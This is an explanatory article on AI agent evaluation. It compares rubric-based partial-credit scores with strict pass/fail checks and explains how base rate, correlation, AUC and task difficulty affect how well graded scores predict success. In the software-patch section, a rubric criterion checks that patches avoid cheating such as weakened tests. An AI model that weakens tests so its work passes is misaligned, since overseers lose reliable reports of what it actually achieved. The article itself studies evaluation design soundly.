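# Partial-credit scores and pass/fail outcomes in AI evaluation: when graded scores predict success and when they mislead

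## What are graded scores and strict outcomes?

Developers test AI systems by giving them tasks and grading the results. Many of these tasks are long, and an AI agent (a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser) may take dozens of steps, such as opening files and running analyses, before it submits a result. One complete run, from the first step to the final answer, is an attempt (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout"). Evaluators grade attempts in two main ways. A strict outcome is a pass or a fail based on a fixed check of the final result. A graded score can fall anywhere between zero and full marks, so an unsuccessful attempt can still earn partial credit.

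### One task, two grades

A task from cancer biology shows the difference. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialBench-Long, a set of 24 tasks in which an agent gets raw data from a biological study and has to reach a scientific conclusion by whatever method it chooses. This task concerns mouse lung tumours that have spread to other organs. The scientists who ran the original study had engineered the tumour cells to collect small inherited edits in their DNA, so cells with similar edits share a recent ancestor. They also measured which genes were active at each spot in slices of tissue. The agent has to work out which patterns of gene activity, or "expression programs", mark the parts of the original tumour most closely related to the distant metastases.

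The agent receives the tissue maps, the tables of edits, reference data from the metastases and a fixed list of candidate programs. To get the answer right it has to make several decisions well:

- combine the tissue maps with the edit tables, instead of relying on gene activity alone
- outline tumour regions whose shape and number are plausible for lung cancer
- link the metastases to those regions by shared edits, not by similar gene activity
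- mark out one connected region that resembles the metastases in lineage
- keep only the programs that hold up across several layers of the tumour

The final answer is a short structured record that names programs from the list and gives each a direction, enriched or depleted.

The checker, the program that produces the strict outcome, reads only that record. The correct answer lists five enriched programs, among them the response to low oxygen and a fibrotic (scarring) program, and two depleted ones. The authors left out collagen deposition and blood-vessel programs, which are biologically plausible in a spreading tumour, because the data did not clearly support them for this region. An agent that makes the first four decisions correctly, then looks at a single layer of the tumour and gets one direction wrong, receives the same fail as an agent that never opened the edit tables.

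A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, and a judge is a language model that decides which of them an attempt meets. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that the word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. For SpatialBench-Long, the task authors wrote each rubric around the key decisions, which they call chokepoints. The judge sees the whole attempt, the task context and the rubric, so an agent that gets only the last decision wrong still gets credit for the earlier ones. Diks and colleagues had four judge models score the attempts and averaged their scores.

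Judges differ in how much they see. Chen and colleagues separate rubrics for the final output from rubrics for the process that led to it. In *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a test of computer-using assistants, the judge runs once for each criterion and gets the agent's full list of actions every time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge only the problem statement and the proposed code change, and the judge could not run the code. A judge can also have material that the graded model lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the judge saw the source passage behind each question.

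### The arithmetic of the two rules

Give each criterion a weight w, and let c be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria met:

rubric score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to train models. Gerek and colleagues use it to evaluate models, with weights of 1 for nice-to-have criteria, 2 for important ones and 3 for must-haves. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that a strict check is a special case of the formula, because a rubric whose only criterion is "the answer is correct" can only give 0 or 1.

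The same verdicts can instead go through an all-pass rule, which Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, write as a product:

all-pass result = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

One missed criterion makes the all-pass product zero. An attempt that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria has a rubric score of 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 and an all-pass result of 0. An attempt that meets only one of the ten scores 0.1, and its all-pass result is also 0. Weights change the rubric score but not the all-pass result. If the criterion missed by the first attempt has weight 3 and the other nine each have weight 1, the first attempt's score falls to 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, and its all-pass result is still 0.

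The gap between the average graded score and the strict pass rate widens as rubrics get longer. An agent that meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, averages 0.9 on a rubric of any length, but it meets all the criteria in only about 35% of attempts when there are ten and about 12% when there are twenty. Tian and colleagues accept this drawback partly because each failure can still be traced to a named criterion.

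Jang and colleagues applied both rules to the same judged attempts at 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average rubric score of 81.8% and met every criterion on 55.4% of tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 54.1% and met every criterion on 29.3%. GPT-5.4 mini and the open-weight Qwen 3.5 35B had similar rubric scores, 48.8% and 42.5%, but GPT-5.4 mini met every criterion on two and a half times as many tasks, 19.0% against 7.6%.

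Some benchmarks slightly relax the rule that an attempt must meet every criterion. In the coding benchmark described in *sudo L7* (2026), an attempt must meet every criterion labelled "crux" or "critical", and a half-met criterion counts as a miss. Lesser criteria never block a pass.

An all-pass result requires a pass on every criterion, but each pass still depends on a judge's opinion. A checker instead compares the final answer with a fixed key. An attempt at the tumour task could therefore satisfy every rubric criterion and fail the checker, or reach the right programs by a poor method and pass the checker.

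Gerek and colleagues define a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the work satisfies 80% of the sampled requirements, weighted by importance. They say it is neither the probability of passing the tests nor the percentage of the task completed.

### Partial credit from tests and reward models

Partial credit can come from a judge applying a rubric or, in an older method from programming, from the share of automatic tests passed. Coding benchmarks usually come with tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it, and the strict outcome requires all of them to pass. In an example from *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a repair that fixes seven of ten such tests scores 0.70, but the task stays unresolved. This score involves no model judgment, but it depends on how someone happened to divide the required behaviour into tests. Gerek and colleagues note that a plain fraction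 does not give more weight to the tests that matter more.

A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, until it gives the preferred response the higher score. It can then score any new response, but it doesn't use a list of criteria, so nobody can look up why a response lost points.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model with several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The most conservative checker accepted 0.3% of the wrong answers but only 10.1% of the right ones. A better checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. With a low cut-off for "correct", the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising the cut-off reduced both figures.

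### Why evaluators want both

Researchers call a signal dense if it is nonzero for most attempts and sparse if it is zero for most. Strict outcomes are sparse on hard tasks. Of the 792 SpatialBench-Long attempts that went to the judges, 47 (5.9%) passed the checker. Among the 770 with valid scores from all four judges, 94.2% had a rubric score above zero. On *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the sister benchmark on single-cell data, 125 of 1,068 attempts (11.7%) passed, and all but two attempts earned some rubric credit.

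Graded scores need to be higher for attempts that came closer to success, and on these benchmarks that is only partly true. Density alone doesn't establish this, since a rubric that gave every attempt a point for opening the data file would also be dense.

When partial-credit points are informative, they help developers diagnose failures. The SpatialBench-Long team read 75 attempts by hand and found that some agents had done most of the analysis but picked the wrong final target, while others had grouped the data by the wrong variable from the start. Pass/fail scoring records both as failures, even though a developer would fix them in different ways.

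Partial credit can also separate systems that almost never succeed. Lewis compared two versions of the software that manages an agent's working memory, using the same model and 183 tasks from a benchmark called FeatureBench. One version solved two tasks completely and the other solved three, too small a difference to choose between them. But on average, one passed 10.5% of a task's target tests and the other passed 19.6%, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. A third use is in training, because some common methods can't improve a model using a batch of attempts that all received the same grade.

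One reason to keep the strict outcome is that a checker gives the same answer the same grade every time. SpatialBench-Long describes its rubric scores as sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt and as a reflection of its developers' current understanding of each task. Another reason is that a user who needs the right conclusion about a tumour gains little from a mostly sound analysis that reaches the wrong one. But the strict check also rejects any valid conclusion that the developers did not anticipate, as SpatialBench-Long acknowledges.

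They considered running strict checks on the intermediate steps as a compromise. They dropped the idea because telling the agent which intermediate results to report would have revealed part of how to solve the task. Their benchmark therefore ranks systems by strict outcomes and keeps rubric scores as a diagnostic.

Other benchmarks use similar pairings. The *sudo L7* benchmark computes a partial-credit reward, but its leaderboard shows the strict pass rate. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, reports that the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0 scores each task by the weighted share of checkpoints passed and counts it as complete only at 1.00. PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate research papers, has a weighted rubric but no pass mark.

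### Base rate, correlation and AUC

Anyone who wants to know how well a graded score predicts the strict outcome needs a few statistics. Six invented attempts are enough to show how they work:

| Attempt | Rubric score | Strict outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | pass |
| B | 0.8 | fail |
| C | 0.6 | pass |
| D | 0.5 | fail |
| E | 0.4 | fail |
| F | 0.1 | fail |

The base rate is the share of all attempts that pass the strict check, here two in six, or 33%. A forecaster who hadn't seen an attempt's score would give it a 33% chance of passing.

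Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. Pearson's version measures how well a straight line fits the relation. When one quantity is a pass or a fail, written as 1 or 0, Pearson's correlation depends on the gap between the average scores of the passes and the fails, the spread of the scores, and the base rate. In the table, the passes average 0.75 and the fails 0.45, and the correlation is 0.54. Spearman's version, which replaces the scores with their ranks, is 0.62.

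AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that medical researchers use to assess diagnostic tests. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher test value than a randomly chosen person without it. For graded attempts, it is the chance that a random pass scores higher than a random fail, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to success has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pass above every fail has an AUC of 1. The table has two passes and four fails, so there are eight ways to pair a pass with a fail. Attempt A scores higher than all four fails, and C scores higher than three of them but lower than B. The AUC is therefore 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875.

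When success is rare, the correlation can fall even if the AUC stays the same. Suppose each of the four fails in the table occurs ten times. There are then 2 passes and 40 fails, a base rate of about 5%, close to that of SpatialBench-Long. Each pass still scores higher than the same proportion of fails, so the AUC remains 0.875. The correlation drops from 0.54 to 0.25, although the average scores of the passes and the fails haven't changed. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, a comparison of measures for yes-or-no predictions, likewise found that AUC stayed mostly flat as the base rate changed.

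A low correlation can therefore occur with a high AUC, and a high AUC does not mean that a high-scoring attempt probably passed. In the original table, one of the two attempts scoring 0.8 or more passed, but with the extra fails, only one in eleven did.

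## How closely do the two agree on the same attempts?

On SpatialBench-Long, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the strict pass/fail outcome but an AUC of 0.79 on the same attempts. The two figures differ mainly because few attempts succeeded. In a study of software patches, rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886. Several other studies that graded attempts both ways found much weaker agreement.

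### The SpatialBench-Long measurement

The 24 tasks draw on four biological studies. Eleven tasks concern pancreatic cancer, five concern the spreading lung tumours described earlier, four concern a brain cancer called glioblastoma, and four concern the optic nerve of ageing mice. Diks and colleagues treated each published conclusion as a candidate answer and tried to reproduce it from the data the agent would receive. They dropped many conclusions that they could not reproduce. Other scientists reviewed the remaining tasks, and the team read attempts by several families of models to find flaws in the questions and answer keys. The team also removed labels that could identify the original study, so that an agent could not answer by recalling the paper.

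After this checking, the task authors chose key decisions for the rubrics, looking for ones that any sound route to the answer should include, such as choosing the right biological comparison or avoiding a known trap.

Diks and colleagues then ran 15 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Each combination made three attempts at every task, for a total of 1,080 attempts, and crashes and timeouts counted as fails. The judges scored the 792 attempts made by the eleven models that ran in a harness called Pi.

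Passing attempts had an average rubric score of 72.2% (95% confidence interval 62.1% to 80.9%), and failing attempts averaged 45.8% (44.1% to 47.5%). The average for passes is less certain because there were only 47. The AUC was 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88), so in roughly one in five pairs of a passing and a failing attempt, the failing one scored higher. Disagreement between judges explains little of this, because the four judges gave very similar scores.

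Some of the agreement arises because the rubric and the checker grade some of the same work. In the lung tumour task, both grade the choice of gene-activity programs, which is the last decision on the rubric. Even so, attempts with a fully correct answer lost more than a quarter of the rubric points on average.

### How rare success lowers the correlation

For a pass/fail outcome, the formula for Pearson's correlation is:

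correlation = (average of passes − average of fails) ÷ spread × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the base rate and the spread is the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. On SpatialBench-Long the gap between the averages is 26.4 points. The base rate is 0.059, which makes the last factor 0.236. For the correlation to come out at 0.24, the spread must be about 26 points:

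26.4 ÷ 26 × 0.236 ≈ 0.24

The gap between passes and fails is therefore substantial, about as large as the spread of the scores. The correlation is low because the last factor shrinks it by three quarters. That factor is largest, at 0.5, when half of all attempts pass.

Simply replacing 0.236 with 0.5 would slightly overstate the correlation at a 50% base rate, because the spread would change too. Part of the 26 points comes from the gap between the two groups. Without that part, the spread inside each group is about 25.2 points, assuming that it is the same for passes and fails. If half the attempts passed, the gap would contribute more, and the overall spread would rise to about 28.5 points:

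26.4 ÷ 28.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.46

The same separation would thus give nearly twice the correlation. The AUC would stay at 0.79.

Rare success also limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose that rubric scores followed a bell curve and that the 5.9% of attempts that passed were the highest-scoring 5.9%. The AUC would be 1, but the correlation would be only about 0.50. At a 50% base rate, the maximum correlation would be about 0.80. The measured 0.24 is therefore about half the maximum for bell-shaped scores at the 5.9% pass rate.

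Spearman's rank correlation has an even simpler relation to the AUC. If few attempts have tied scores,

rank correlation ≈ 3.46 × (AUC − 0.5) × √(p × (1 − p))

For SpatialBench-Long this gives 3.46 × 0.29 × 0.236 ≈ 0.24, the value Diks and colleagues reported. The rank correlation adds almost no information about the rubric beyond the AUC and the base rate.

The single-cell benchmark scBench-Long is a natural comparison with SpatialBench-Long because largely the same team built it to the same design, and its base rate of passing is twice as high. Its 21 tasks include identifying which immune cells react to a melanoma and working out what changes in the lungs of people who died of COVID-19. Diks and colleagues found that passing attempts averaged 75.9% and failing ones 58.7%. This 17.2-point gap is smaller than on SpatialBench-Long, but the scores were also less spread out, with an implied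 standard deviation of about 19 points. The AUC was 0.77 and the Pearson correlation 0.29.

The correlation between rubric scores and success is higher on scBench-Long, 0.29 against 0.24, but this doesn't show that the rubrics predicted success better there. The higher base rate is enough to explain the higher correlation, since the formula for ranks gives 0.30 for scBench-Long, which matches the reported figure. The AUC is slightly lower on scBench-Long, and the difference is well within the uncertainty.

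With a correlation of 0.24, a straight-line prediction from the score would still account for about 6% of the variation in outcomes (0.24 squared). When nearly every attempt fails, the best guess for a single attempt is usually "fail", whatever its score. The AUC is more useful for ranking attempts.

### Rubric scores for software patches

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well rubric scores predict whether a software repair works. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts at each problem, each producing a proposed code change, or patch. Hidden tests determined the strict pass/fail outcome by checking that the patch fixed the problem and had not broken anything that already worked.

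A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rubric for each problem. It had up to 30 turns to search the project's files, read the relevant code and run commands. It could see the existing tests, but it had no access to the hidden tests, the human-written repair or the project's version history. Its rubrics averaged more than 20 criteria, in four groups:

- whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient
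- whether the patch does what the problem description asks
- whether the patch avoids cheating and needless disruption, such as weakened tests or mass renaming
- whether the changed code should behave correctly when it runs

The judge, GPT-5, received the problem description, the final patch and a rubric with criteria weighted from 1 to 3. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the record of the agent's work because earlier research had found that an agent's written reasoning can unduly influence a judge's verdict.

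The scores separated passing from failing patches with an AUC of 0.886. Most passing patches scored between 0.85 and 1.0. Failing patches varied widely but often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. They lost points for unnecessary edits, missed requirements and problems with how the code would run. They usually kept the points for avoiding cheating and disruption, so those criteria did little to distinguish them from passing patches.

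Raghavendra and colleagues also reported an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.722. For any cut-off score, precision is the share of patches above it that pass the tests, and recall is the share of all passing patches that lie above it. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area summarises precision over all levels of recall. A score unrelated to success would get an area equal to the share of all patches that pass, which was 0.226 here.

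Unlike the AUC, this measure depends on the base rate. If 60% of passing patches and 5% of failing patches scored above a cut-off, then among 1,000 patches with a base rate of 22.6%, about 136 passes and 39 fails would score above it, for a precision of 78%. With SpatialBench-Long's base rate, about 35 passes and 47 fails would score above it, and precision would drop to 43%. A precision-recall area of 0.722 therefore can't be used to predict what equally good rubrics would achieve on tasks that agents almost always fail.

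The rank formula allows a comparison of the three sets of attempts at equal base rates. The correlations in the table are calculated from the AUCs:

| Attempts | Base rate | AUC | Rank correlation at own base rate | If 5.9% passed | If 50% passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialBench-Long | 5.9% | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| scBench-Long | 11.7% | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Software patches | 22.6% | 0.886 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

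The patch scores appear more closely related to success than the SpatialBench-Long scores, 0.56 against 0.24, but most of that difference comes from their different base rates of success. If success had been equally rare in both, the figures would have been 0.32 and 0.24.

### What could explain the remaining gap

The base rate alone cannot explain the difference between AUCs of 0.79 and 0.886. Chance might explain some of it, since the interval around SpatialBench-Long's 0.79 extends to 0.88. The studies also differ in who wrote the rubrics, what the judge read and whose attempts it graded.

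Access to the code improves a software rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a second set of rubrics from the problem descriptions alone. For one problem in a parser, the rubric written without access required changes to the code paths that handle comparisons. The rubric written with access named the missing method and the class it belonged in, which is much easier to check. When rubrics were used to choose one patch out of sixteen, using those written without access lowered the share of problems solved by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points for a second model's.

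But this is unlikely to explain why SpatialBench-Long had the lower AUC. The scientists who wrote its rubrics had worked with the data and knew the accepted answers, so if anything they had more information than the agent that wrote the software rubrics.

A more plausible explanation is what the judge reads. The tests run the patch, so a judge that reads the patch sees most of what determines the result. On SpatialBench-Long, the judge awards many of its points for decisions made along the way, which the checker ignores, so an agent can earn those points and still choose the wrong answer. In the attempts that the team reviewed by hand, models from OpenAI and Anthropic most often failed in this way, at the final decision after substantial analysis. One wrong line can also ruin an otherwise good patch, but that line is part of what the judge reads.

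The SpatialBench-Long AUC also pools eleven models, while the patch AUC comes from one, Qwen3-32B. If the judges favour the working style of some models regardless of their results, pooling those models will lower the AUC. Qwen3-32B's mistakes may also have been easy to spot, since it is much weaker than the models that wrote and applied the rubrics. Both AUCs are pooled over tasks, so either could partly reflect which tasks were easy, although on SpatialBench-Long a related correlation remained after correcting for this.

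Judges that assess the patch itself can still have a low AUC. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 776 coding attempts, balanced between passes and fails, with 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Each judge gave an overall verdict on whether the patch was correct, without scoring a rubric. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, had an AUC of 0.759 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.595 on Multi-SWE-bench Flash. The OpenHands Critic, a smaller model that other developers had trained for this purpose, was close to chance on both, at 0.486 and 0.522.

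Zeng and colleagues' own system reached 0.810 and 0.721. It compares the problem with a known correct repair and writes two to four questions, such as where the repair should take effect and what else it might break. Separate agents search the project's files for answers, and the system uses what they find to judge the patch. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 could come from the search, its training on 3,700 problems with known test results, or both.

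GPT-5.4's AUC fell by 0.16 between two sets of coding problems, more than the difference of about 0.10 between SpatialBench-Long and the patch study. The particular tasks and judge matter at least as much as whether the work is in biology or software, so the difference of about 0.10 doesn't show a general contrast between the two fields.

### Scores for good working practice

Some rubrics mainly measure how well the agent worked, and their scores have predicted results poorly. In *BIABench*, a benchmark of 16 microscope image analysis tasks, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) gave each run an outcome score and a process score. The outcome score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's files match the published result, for instance how well its cell outlines overlap with the correct ones. A judge assigns the process score after reading the code, logs, figures and reports the agent left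 behind. The rubric covers every stage from loading the images to writing the report, and Pan and colleagues designed it to be independent of the final number.

Pan and colleagues ran six agents on the same underlying model, three times per task. Safety filters blocked six runs, which left 282. The correlation between process and outcome scores was 0.29, the same as on scBench-Long, but rare success cannot explain it here because the outcome was a graded score and the agents averaged between 0.50 and 0.65. When they left out the runs with outcomes close to zero, the correlation fell to 0.09. The process score could help to separate near-total failures from the other runs, but it was very little help in telling which of those other runs were more accurate.

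One possible cause is that the judge gave almost no run a process score below 0.5, and scores that barely differ can't track large differences in results. But poor grading by the judge model does not seem to be the main problem. A cell biologist graded 20 of the runs with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's decisions, and the two agreed on 87% of the criteria that both decided. The biologist's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcomes. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a relation, since the data would fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.42, but they give no sign that an expert judge would have predicted the outcomes well.

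The rubric probably matters more. A run can earn points for a reasonable method, clear figures and good documentation even if it measures the wrong thing. SpatialBench-Long's rubrics concentrate on decisions that the right answer depends on, so their scores are more likely to track whether the answer is right.

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026), a coding benchmark, found a similar result. It scored about 410 runs on engineering discipline, including planning, testing, recovering from errors and stopping when a task is impossible. Software extracted most of these measures from the record of each run, and a judge model assessed qualities such as how well the agent broke down its plan. Four harnesses ran the same model on 100 tasks. The harness with the highest average process score, 0.53, also had the highest average outcome score, 0.83.

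That comparison is weak evidence that discipline predicts success. The other three harnesses had almost identical process scores (0.39 to 0.41) but outcomes ranging from 0.64 to 0.72. The association between harnesses therefore depends on the leading one, Agent-Rigor, which Madiraju and Madiraju built themselves. It forces the model to plan, which the process score rewards. Within each harness, they found no statistically significant correlation between process and outcome across tasks.

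### Keeping the two measurements separate

*BiomniBench* cannot show whether its rubric scores predict success, because it relies entirely on judged scores and has no separate outcome to test them against. Experts wrote rubrics for its 100 biomedical data-analysis tasks, in many cases working with an author of the original research, and the benchmark grades the full record of each attempt. *BiomniBench* objects to grading the outcome alone because an agent may reach a correct answer through memory or luck, and because a valid alternative analysis may lead to a different answer.

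When an evaluation reports both a partial-credit score and a pass/fail outcome, the two may share information. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping assistants on 5,648 real sessions from an online platform. The assistant sees a customer's search, a selection of their past activity and about 14 products they considered, and it ranks five of those products. The strict outcome is whether the five include the product the customer bought. Random ranking would succeed about 35% of the time, and the best models reached about 78% on vague searches.

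Three judge models scored intermediate steps, such as how well the assistant had understood the search and which preferences it had drawn from the customer's history. Yang and colleagues plotted these scores against the strict outcome and found that models with higher scores also succeeded more often, but they did not report a correlation or an AUC. A larger problem is that the judges compared each answer with a description of the customer's goal that GPT-4.1 had written knowing what the customer bought. Some criteria also count how many of the inferred preferences support the purchased item. An assistant will therefore tend to do well on both measures simply because it favours the right product.

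*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) describes a way to avoid such overlap. The researchers tested whether a judge's score could predict a later consequence of an attempt, which they calculated by running code with a file that neither the agent nor the judge had seen. The score had to improve on a prediction based only on whether the attempt succeeded and what it cost. Scores from four judge models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not measurably improve the prediction, but scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters did on the same attempts.

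## Does the score reflect the attempt or the difficulty of the task?

A rubric score can predict success because the judge recognised good or bad work in the attempt. It may also do so because the task is easy, so most attempts at it score well and many pass. Pooled statistics, such as the AUCs of 0.79 for SpatialBench-Long and 0.886 for software patches, reflect both effects. Within-task statistics hold difficulty fixed by comparing only attempts at the same task.

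A score that reflects task difficulty can help people decide which tasks need a human check. But choosing the best of several attempts at one task requires a score that distinguishes between those attempts. The training method GRPO also requires such a score, because it compares attempts at the same task. Rubric scores for software patches do distinguish between attempts at the same task. The evidence from SpatialBench-Long suggests the same, but it is weaker than it first appears.

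### How an easy task creates a link

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one. The judge gives every attempt at the easy task 80 points out of 100 and every attempt at the hard task 40. Five attempts at the easy task pass, and none at the hard task do.

With 5 passes and 15 fails, there are 75 ways to pair a pass with a fail. In 50 of these pairs the fail comes from the hard task, so the pass scores higher. In the other 25, both attempts come from the easy task and their scores tie, which counts as half:

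AUC = (50 + 12.5) ÷ 75 = 0.83

The correlation is 0.58. Passes average 80 points and fails about 53, a gap of 27 points, almost the same as the 26-point gap on SpatialBench-Long. But the score cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task, so using it to pick one of the ten attempts at the easy task would be no better than picking at random.

Easy tasks can raise rubric scores because agents complete more of the steps and because judges find correct work easier to recognise. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check each other's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the problems got easier, the models accepted a larger share of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. The models gave a single verdict without a rubric, but a judge deciding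 whether an attempt meets a criterion could also miss correct work more often on harder tasks.

Differences between tasks can also make a good score look uninformative when results are pooled. Suppose the easy task has a demanding rubric, and its five passes each score 50 while its five fails each score 30. The hard task has a lenient rubric, and its one pass scores 90 while its nine fails each score 70. Within each task, the score ranks every pass above every fail. But the pooled AUC is only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, because the easy task's five passes score lower than the hard task's nine fails.

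### Splitting the AUC into two parts

The AUC is an average over pairs of a pass and a fail, so anyone can split it by sorting the pairs into two groups. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the result as an identity. Let λ be the share of pass–fail pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. Then:

pooled AUC = λ × within-task AUC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUC

The within-task AUC is the chance that the pass scores higher when both attempts are at the same task, and the between-task AUC is the same chance when they are at different tasks. In the first example λ is 25 ÷ 75, or one third. The within-task AUC is 0.5, because all those pairs tie, and the between-task AUC is 1:

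⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 1 = 0.83

The within-task AUC weights each task by its number of pass–fail pairs. A task has no such pairs if all its attempts pass or all fail. If a study has only one attempt per task, λ is zero and the pooled AUC contains no within-task comparisons.

Even with repeated attempts, λ is very small on a benchmark with many tasks. The judges scored 33 attempts at each SpatialBench-Long task, so each pass can be compared with at most 32 fails from its own task, out of about 745 fails in total. λ is therefore at most about 4%, and raising the within-task AUC from 0 to 1 would raise the pooled AUC by only about 0.04. In the patch study, with 16 attempts at each of 500 problems, λ is at most about 0.2%. Almost all the comparisons behind both pooled AUCs are between attempts at different tasks.

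Difficulty alone could produce high values in these comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 51.4% of the software problems at least once in 16 attempts. If every attempt at those 257 problems scored 1 and every attempt at the other 243 scored 0, the AUC would be 0.81, not far below the rubrics' 0.886, even though the scores would not depend on the patches at all.

Diks and colleagues report that five of the 21 tasks in scBench-Long, the single-cell benchmark, had no successful attempts, while the easiest had 26 passes in 51 attempts. Scoring attempts only by task, with a high score for the easiest task, a low score for the five unsolved tasks and the same middle score for the rest, would produce an AUC of 0.70. The rubrics reached 0.77. No judge could use these task-based scores in practice, since they are built from the results, but they show that a pooled AUC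 of 0.8 establishes little about individual attempts.

### What happened to other predictors

Several researchers have measured how well predictors perform both across pooled tasks and within individual tasks. Most of this work concerns predictors other than rubrics, so it shows how large the effect of task difficulty can be, but not how large it is for rubric scores.

Bulut studied probes, simple classifiers that predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Earlier research had reported that a probe could do this after the model had written only four tokens (words or pieces of words). Bulut reconstructed that experiment using a public collection of 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each. On a sample of eight attempts per problem, the pooled AUC was 0.849, close to the earlier result. On the 22 problems with enough passes and fails to compare,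 the within-problem AUC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), or 0.515 when each problem was weighted by its number of pass–fail pairs, as in the identity. Both values are consistent with chance, so the probe had mostly detected which problems were easy.

Bulut also built a predictor that doesn't use the attempt itself, only the share of other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. On 192,315 attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the predictor's AUC was 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to use. Within a problem, the predictor scores every failing attempt higher than every passing one. For example, if five of ten attempts pass, each passing attempt has four passes among the other nine, while each failing attempt has five.

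When a study has only one attempt per problem, researchers can still check whether a predictor that uses the attempt does better than one that uses only the question. Bulut ran this test on two small models. Using only information about the question gave an AUC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the attempt gave 0.85. The confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so the test detected no benefit but could not rule out a moderate one.

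Some predictors remain partly useful for comparing attempts at the same task. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly five models favoured their most likely next token over the alternatives, averaged over each answer to mathematics and science questions. This measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.799 when all questions were pooled, but only 0.583 when answers to the same question were compared. About 99% of the pooled pairs came from different questions, so the within-question result barely affected the pooled figure. Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in the answer, while information about whether the answer was right was concentrated near the end.

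In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found a similar gap for predictors of whether a program would pass its tests. They trained the predictors on solutions in one programming language and tested them on solutions in another. The pooled AUCs were 0.67 to 0.81, but the within-problem AUCs were 0.58 to 0.64. For one of the two models, the trained predictors did better when the language stayed the same, with within-problem AUCs of 0.69 to 0.78.

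These predictors use a model's internal states or the probabilities it assigns to words. A judge with a rubric assesses the work itself, so it may be better at telling apart attempts at the same task.

### Judges and reward models

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested scores that were closer to rubric scores. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 user requests from 0 to 100, without a list of criteria. The correlation between these scores and reference scores for quality was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same request. Differences between requests accounted for about 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

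The low within-request correlation limited how well the judge could pick the best response. Landesberg found that choosing the response the judge scored highest brought only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same request tied in about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with two responses per request, having the judge compare them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%, so the judge could often detect differences that its scores didn't record.

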